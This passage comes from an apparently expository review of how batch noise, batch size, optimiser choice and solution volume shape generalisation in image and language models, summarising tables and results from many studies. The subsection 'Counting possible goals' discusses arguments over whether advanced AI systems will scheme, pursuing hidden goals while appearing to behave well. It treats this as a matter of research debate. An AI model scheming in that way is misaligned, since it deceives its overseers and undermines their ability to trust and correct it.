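| MNIST, 30 | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| FashionMNIST, 30 | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 |
| FashionMNIST, 300 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 |
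| FashionMNIST, 600 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

Small-batch training beat a random draw by an average of 23 percentage points with 30 training examples, 10 points with 300 and 8.5 points with 600, although the gap widened slightly between 300 and 600 examples in three of the six combinations of network and data set. The peak in volume also narrowed as the training set grew. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

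The trend could reconcile Peleg and Hein's result with that of Yang and colleagues, but only if it continues past 600 examples, because gradient training was still 5 to 14 points ahead at that size. The gap also narrowed partly because all the accuracies were rising towards 100%. For the base network on MNIST, a random draw made 1.7 times as many test errors as full-batch training when both used 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many when both used 600. On FashionMNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

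Batch noise does not seem to cause the advantage. Full-batch training was more accurate than small-batch training in 16 of the 18 comparisons, though often by less than the variation between runs. Both methods used the Adam optimiser and a technique for training binary weights, so the results may not carry over to plain SGD on ordinary networks.

### Why random networks compute simple functions

Networks drawn at random from those that fit the training data do far better than chance on new data, because many more parameter settings compute simple functions than complicated ones. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) gave early evidence that SGD has the same bias. In a small network, two variants of SGD found particular functions about as often as nearly uniform sampling of the zero-error region would. Mingard, Valle-Pérez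 and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, repeated the comparison for a range of architectures and data sets. They found a strong correlation between the probability that SGD reaches a function and the probability of drawing it at random from the networks that fit the data. The random draws strongly favoured simple functions with low error.

Both studies estimated the random-draw probabilities with a Gaussian process, which describes the outputs of a random network exactly only at infinite width. Peleg and Hein object that the approximation does not apply to practical networks. The optimiser could also matter even if SGD's probabilities correlate strongly with those of random draws. The probabilities of different functions vary by many orders of magnitude, so the correlation can be strong even if SGD is ten times as likely as a random draw to find the better functions.

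A counting argument explains the preference for simple functions. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) attributes it to Buzaglo and colleagues, who developed it in 2024 for weights that take one of q possible values. Suppose a small network with w units per layer labels the data perfectly. A larger network, with W units in each of D layers, computes the same function if w units per layer copy the small network and receive nothing from the others. This fixes about wW of the W² weights in each layer, and the rest can take any value. A random draw therefore matches the small network with a probability p of at least about q^(−wWD).

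Guess-and-check then needs at most about 1/p draws. A function that is wrong on a share ε of new inputs fits n training examples with probability at most e^(−εn). Such a function is therefore unlikely to appear before a good one when n is well above log(1/p)/ε, and the error of a random network that fits the data is at most of order

wWD log q / n.

For w = 10, W = 1,000, D = 5 and q = 3, the bound requires about 550,000 examples for an error of 10%, fewer than the network's roughly 5 million weights. The bound gets worse in proportion to W, but the random networks in Peleg and Hein's tests predicted about as well at every width, so the bound probably overstates the effect of width.

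With continuous weights, exact copies of the small network have zero volume. Madhow and Wang solved this by counting all the networks near an exact copy whose outputs stay within a small tolerance of the copy's. In general, this multiplies the bound by the depth of the small network, because the effects of small weight changes can grow exponentially from layer to layer. They also allowed some training labels to be wrong. If a fixed share is wrong, the bound is roughly W times that share, so with 1% wrong labels it is uninformative for layers much wider than 100 units. These theorems explain why a random solution can generalise, but they don't show whether SGD finds a better one.

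Pakman and colleagues regard the preference for simple functions as the more basic explanation. Whether a solution generalises depends on both the training set and the new data, so a claim about the volume of good solutions is incomplete unless we also say what the network has to predict.

### The odds of drawing a trained language model

The chance of drawing a trained network at random is extremely small. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) studied Pythia 31M, a small language model. They estimated the probability that a random initialisation lands in a region around the trained weights where the model's predictions stay almost the same, within 0.01 nats of Kullback–Leibler divergence on a sample of text. They put it at one in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸), where the denominator is a one followed by 360 million zeros.

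The method follows random directions away from the trained weights and records how far it can go before the predictions change too much. In millions of dimensions, almost every direction misses the few along which the region of similar predictions extends furthest, so a simple average is usually millions of orders of magnitude too small. Scherlis and Belrose reduced the error by sampling flatter directions more often, using gradient statistics that Adam already stores. They say it is still unclear how close the estimates are to the true values.

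The tiny probability does not refute the volume hypothesis, which depends on the relative volume of good and bad solutions. To test this, Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters on CIFAR-10, and a "poisoned" copy that was also trained to do badly on some held-out images. Both fitted the training data, but the poisoned network generalised worse. By the end of training, the region around it was smaller than the region around the normal network, although it had been larger for much of the run. This supports the hypothesis only weakly, because it compares the regions around two particular networks, and bad solutions could still take up more volume in total if there were enough of them.

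Scherlis and Belrose doubt the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which training samples networks exactly in proportion to the initial probability of their weights and how well they fit the data. After gradient descent has run for time t, the spread of the weights along a direction of curvature h is proportional to e^(−ht), whereas in an exact random sample it would be proportional to 1/√h. They find it more plausible that this proportionality holds between whole basins of the loss than within a single basin.

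### Counting possible goals

The same question arises in a dispute about whether advanced AI systems will scheme, that is, pursue hidden goals while appearing to behave well. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, described a counting argument for expecting it: many more goals would lead a model to scheme than to behave well for its own sake, so training is more likely to produce a schemer, other things being equal. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks never generalise. Almost every function that gives the right answers to 992 training problems in four-digit addition fails on the other problems, yet trained networks generalise. One commenter answered that the argument should count parameter settings instead of functions, which would predict generalisation because simpler functions have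 more settings. On this view, a counting argument about goals can still work if it weights each goal by the parameter space it occupies, but there is no agreed way to assign those weights. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox, in which the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is ⅓, ½ or ¼, depending on how one draws the chord. It accepts that counting provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers train AI systems. Experiments on random networks have measured the volume of solutions by accuracy, not by goals, so they do not show which weights would be right.

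## How much the noise matters in trained image and language models

In Pakman and colleagues' small binary networks, full-batch training usually predicted new data slightly better than small-batch training. But people who train larger image classifiers have long reported that test accuracy falls beyond some batch size. Batch noise is a likely cause, but its effect is hard to isolate. With the number of epochs fixed, larger batches also mean fewer updates. They also change the effect of batch normalisation, which many networks use to rescale their activations using averages over the batch.

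### The large-batch gap

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained six networks with Adam, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training data. They ran each setting from five random starts until the loss stopped falling. The sharpness columns give the largest rise in the loss they could find when each weight w moves by at most 0.001(|w| + 1), as a percentage of one plus the loss. This measure is closer to the largest Hessian eigenvalue than to the trace.

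| Network and data | Test accuracy, small / large batch | Sharpness, small / large batch |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% / 97.8% | 1.2 / 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.0% / 59.5% | 1.4 / 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% / 77.3% | 28.6 / 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% / 87.3% | 8.7 / 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% / 46.5% | 29.9 / 259 |
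| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% / 57.8% | 12.8 / 422 |

Keskar and colleagues concluded that small-batch noise pushes a model out of sharp minima, while large batches leave it near the minimum closest to its start. The sharpness figures are weaker support than they look, because the measure depends on how a ReLU network's weights are scaled and so is open to Dinh and colleagues' rescaling objection. The accuracy gap between small-batch and large-batch training is real, but it has more than one possible cause. On TIMIT, for example, the large-batch network also fitted its training data less well, classifying 98.4% of it correctly against 99.99% for the small-batch network.

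*Train longer, generalize better* (2017) attributed much of the generalisation gap between small-batch and large-batch training to the training recipe. Adjusting the step size, the number of updates and batch normalisation reduced the gap for moderately large batches.

### Equal numbers of updates

Smith, Elsen and De (2020) designed an experiment to meet these objections in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They trained a 16-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 9,765 updates at every batch size and tuned the step size separately for each. They always applied batch normalisation to groups of 64 images and kept momentum and weight decay fixed.

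| Batch size | Passes through the data | Final training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 0.232 | 93.5% |
| 2,048 | 400 | 0.058 | 94.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 0.017 | 94.6% |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 0.019 | 92.5% |
| 32,768 | 6,400 | 0.039 | 89.9% |

The smallest batches did not give the best test accuracy, because 50 passes through the data were too few for the network to fit it well. But the network trained with batches of 32,768 had a lower training loss than the one trained with batches of 2,048, and its test accuracy was still five points lower, so a failure to fit the data cannot explain the drop. Smith, Elsen and De saw similar drops on CIFAR-100, in networks without batch normalisation, and in a recurrent network and an autoencoder.

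Their explanation uses η/B, the ratio of step size to batch size, which sets the strength of the noise. To keep this ratio constant, the step size has to grow in proportion to the batch size, and eventually the curvature of the loss makes such steps unstable. Going from a batch of 2,048 to 32,768 would require steps 16 times as large, but the best step size in the search was only four times as large.

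Noise helped mainly early in training. At a batch size of 64, Smith, Elsen and De raised the training budget from 50 to 6,400 epochs and tuned the initial and final step sizes independently. Beyond 400 epochs, the best initial step size for test accuracy stayed constant, while the best final one kept falling. This timing fits better with explanations in which large, noisy steps shape the model before it has fitted its data, as in the loss plateaus that Andriushchenko and colleagues studied, than with a slow drift that begins after the fit.

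### More noise at the same batch size

Noise can also be varied while the batch size stays fixed. Mori and Ueda (2020), in *Improved generalization by noise enhancement*, drew two independent batches at each step, with gradients g₁ and g₂, and updated the weights with

αg₁ + (1 − α)g₂.

The coefficients add up to 1, so the average update is unchanged, but the variance of the noise is multiplied by α² + (1 − α)². With α = 10 this factor is 181, which gives a batch of 5,000 as much noise variance as an ordinary batch of about 28.

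On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network trained with batches of 5,000 and noise amplified with α = 10 reached 88.3% test accuracy, compared with 88.1% for the best ordinary batch size, 100. On CIFAR-100 and FashionMNIST, large batches with amplified noise also did about as well as the best small batches. Mori and Ueda used Adam without weight decay or data augmentation, so neither can explain the large-batch results. However, they stopped each run at a fixed training loss, and noisier runs needed more updates to get there, so the number of updates remains a confound.

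### Training on the full batch

In *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tried to match SGD without batch noise. Their baseline was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, momentum and weight decay. They then switched to the full batch and changed the training recipe one piece at a time.

| Training | Updates | Accuracy on held-out images |
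|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.7% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.4% |
| Full batch, longer run, gentler schedule | 3,000 | 87.4% |
| The same, with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.9% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and doubled step size | 3,000 | 95.5% |
| The same, with the penalty on smaller blocks | 3,000 | 95.7% |

Clipping shortens any gradient longer than 0.25, which limits how far one update can move the weights. This matters because the loss spikes suddenly during full-batch training near the edge of stability. Longer training and clipping closed 18 points of the 20-point gap between full-batch training and SGD, and brought the training loss to about the same level. Most of the original gap therefore came from poor optimisation.

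The last two percentage points of accuracy needed the gradient penalty. Geiping and colleagues divided the training set into fixed blocks of 128 images, later 32, and penalised the average squared length of the block gradients. Smith, Dherin and colleagues derived the same term, with the same coefficient of η/4, as the hidden effect of SGD's finite steps. Adding it to SGD barely changed the accuracy (95.8%), as expected if SGD already applies it.

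Noise is therefore replaceable in this network, but reproducing its effect required other methods drawn from the theory of SGD. The penalty still uses differences between groups of examples, but without sampling them at random. Every run also kept its weight decay, and the comparison covers accuracy, not whether the networks make the same predictions.

Random sampling contributed little. When Geiping and colleagues gave SGD the same batches in the same order in every epoch, it still reached 95.3%. The small remaining drop in accuracy seems to come from batch normalisation, because it almost disappeared in networks that normalise without using the batch. Full-batch training without added noise reached 75.4%. Adding noise to the gradients cut this to 61.4%, and noise proportional to the gradient raised it only to 79.3%.

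Randomly cropping and flipping images also adds noise. To remove it, the researchers fixed ten altered copies of every image in advance. Full-batch training with clipping and the penalty then reached 95.1%, and SGD on the same enlarged data reached 95.2%. Without any altered copies, SGD scored 84.3% with its default settings and 90.1% with twice the step size, while full-batch training scored 89.2%. Doubling the step size therefore improved SGD by 5.8 percentage points, while the tuned methods differed by 0.9.

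### When every example is new

Language model pretraining usually uses each passage of text about once, so each batch is a fresh sample. The batch gradient therefore equals, on average, the gradient of the expected loss on new text, and the batch loss measured before the update is a test loss.

The theory of drift along the set of global optima assumes a model that has fitted its data. A language model can't do this in pretraining, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty and because the data far outnumber the parameters. For example, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, studied OLMo 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, with a training budget of about 600 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 600 prediction targets per parameter. The symmetries of the weights still leave many settings that compute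 the same function, and noise may move a model among them. For predictions, the question is whether noise leads training towards a different function or only slows progress towards the same one.

In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) compared training on fresh data with training on repeated data. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, five million synthetic images modelled on CIFAR-10, and GPT-2-small, a 124-million-parameter language model, on web text. Some runs used only new examples, while others reused a subset of 50,000 images or about 100 million tokens. They also trained an ImageNet classifier, using ten epochs of altered images to approximate a single pass.

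When training repeated the same data, large batches led at first but levelled off at a worse test result than small ones. With fresh data, large batches were ahead after any given number of updates. Small batches still save computation there, since each update needs less, but they did not reach a better solution.

Vyas and colleagues tested whether large batches did better because they found a better path that noisy runs cannot reach. They raised the batch size of GPT-2-small from 64 to 512 after 2,880 updates, 60% of the way through the run. The loss dropped sharply and then followed almost the same curve as a run that had used 512 throughout, shifted in time, so the noisy run had been on the same path but behind.

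They also compared predictions, measuring the distance between two models as half the sum of the absolute differences between their output probabilities. After they raised the batch size, the formerly noisy model was about as far from a low-noise model with the same loss as two low-noise models with different random starts were from each other. A model that kept its small batches was further away. This test would miss differences smaller than those between random starts and differences that appear only on unusual inputs. Gradients from batches of 512 also still contain noise.

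A quadratic loss shows why noise might only scatter training runs around the noise-free path. The gradient is then linear in the weights, so noise with an average of zero leaves the average weights exactly on that path, though the scatter raises the average loss. In a neural network the curvature varies with the weights, which makes the slow drift possible, so the quadratic case is only an illustration and the main evidence comes from experiments.

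Vyas and colleagues found that weight decay could still improve results in a single pass over the data, so other biases can help there even without a benefit from noise.

### A solvable case with one pass

One pass of SGD can reach a global optimum if the targets contain no noise. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) analyses a two-layer network whose hidden units square their inputs. The network is trained on a stream of random inputs to match a "teacher" network of the same kind.

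Rotating the hidden units' weights among themselves leaves the output unchanged, so the zero-loss solutions form a continuous set, and they all compute the same function. With six hidden units and a teacher network with three, this set has 12 dimensions.

With small steps, SGD follows gradient flow on the expected loss and ends at the zero-loss solution closest to the starting weights, as in linear regression, even though the network is not linear. A quantity that depends on the overlap between the two networks' weights stays constant throughout training, so Bocchi and colleagues could predict the end point from the start. Extra hidden units only modestly shortened the long plateau before learning speeds up.

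In this limit, the end point depends only on the starting weights, not on batch noise. This agrees with Vyas and colleagues' finding about learned functions. The limit is weaker evidence about the weights of language models, because uncertainty about the next word keeps their gradients noisy. That noise could keep rebalancing the weights, as in Xu and colleagues' conjecture about sharpening.

### Batch size and speed in language models

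Much of the research on batch size in language models is about training efficiency. The critical batch size is the largest that gives about as low a loss as smaller batches after the same number of tokens. Merrill and colleagues measured it by restarting OLMo models from saved checkpoints with different batch sizes and training each copy on two billion tokens. They counted a batch size as acceptable if its loss was at most 0.01 higher. In models with one and seven billion parameters, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens.

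They then trained the smaller model, doubling the batch size twice as the critical batch size grew. It reached a slightly lower loss than the original run with 43% fewer updates. Less noise did no harm as measured by the loss, but they did not compare the two models' predictions.

Above the critical batch size, the choice of optimiser starts to matter. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, trained language models on 1.7 billion tokens with five optimisers, retuning each one at each batch size. SOAP, which rescales gradients using matrices of past gradient statistics, had the lowest loss with batches of 128,000 to one million tokens. With two million tokens it fell to third, 0.021 nats behind Shampoo, a related method. Runs at that size have only about 800 updates, so this ranking largely reflects which optimiser makes the fastest progress in few steps.

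Large batches slow progress mainly in a few directions. Suppose an optimiser takes steps of fixed length, using only the sign of the gradient, and the batch size grows 16-fold. A common rule multiplies the step size by the square root of this increase, or 4. In a direction where noise is much larger than the gradient, the larger batch also makes the average sign about four times as strong, so one large-batch step covers about the same distance as 16 small-batch steps. In a steep direction where the sign is already reliable, the large-batch step is still only 4 times as long, so it covers a quarter of the distance of 16 small-batch steps.

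Dang and colleagues raised the batch size 16-fold partway through a run with the Muon optimiser. They kept small-batch updates in the 768 steepest of about 85 million directions and used large-batch updates in the rest. For most of the run, this removed between 35% and 59.5% of the extra loss that the larger batch caused over the next 1,024 small-batch steps. Keeping small-batch updates in 768 random directions instead changed the extra loss by at most 3%. The effect vanished at the end of training, when the step size had decayed. Large batches thus seem to hurt mainly by delaying progress in steep directions. Keskar and colleagues had proposed a different mechanism, the selection of flat minima.

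### When the optimiser normalises the gradient

Batch noise does not change the average update of plain SGD at a given point, but it does change the average update of optimisers that apply a nonlinear function to the noisy gradient. One example is Muon, now used for large language models, which replaces each weight matrix's gradient with a matrix that has the same singular vectors but singular values all equal to 1.

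Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, worked out the consequence for a two-layer linear network. Let θ be a singular value of the learned matrix and λ its target. With full batches and θ below λ, Muon increases θ at the rate √θ, whatever the target, so strong and weak patterns grow together. With Gaussian gradient noise of standard deviation s, the average rate becomes

√θ · erf((λ − θ)/(s√2)),

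where erf, the error function, is nearly linear close to zero and levels off at 1. For s = 10 and θ close to zero, the second factor is 0.16 for a target of 2 and 0.08 for a target of 1. Noise therefore makes the stronger pattern grow about twice as fast, and the model learns patterns roughly in order of strength, as gradient flow does.

In this model the data determine the final matrix, so noise changes only the order of learning, though it can change the learned function if training stops early. Jacobs and Burkholz also found that smaller batches gave internal activations of lower effective rank in vision transformers and language models. This is evidence that batch noise can affect more than speed in language models. It does not show that the runs approach different functions, because effective rank can also change during training.

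The choice of optimiser has a larger documented effect than the batch size. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on ImageNet with SGD, Adam and Muon. They also trained language models of 124 and 354 million parameters with Adam and Muon, but not SGD, which trains such models poorly. Muon's models did better on corrupted images and text and adapted better to new tasks, and their internal activations had higher effective rank. The comparison matched the amount of training but not the final loss, so part of the advantage may come from Muon's faster progress.

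*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) argues that Muon loses the simplicity bias of gradient descent because it learns all patterns at once, and reports a toy task in which a simplified Muon tended not to learn representations that generalise. A weaker simplicity bias can also help. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), Adam was less prone to this bias than SGD and generalised better on data with misleading correlations. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) proves that, even without batch noise, Adam and Muon each tend to maximise a margin measured in their own norm. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues from such differences that researchers should design optimisers for the solutions they produce as well as for their speed.

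Differences between optimisers also carry over into later training. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) found that Muon performed worse than Adam when fine-tuning models pretrained with Adam. Their evidence suggests that the switch disrupted knowledge from pretraining. The gap narrowed when they restricted the updates to low-rank changes. Two models with similar pretraining losses can therefore respond differently to the same further training.
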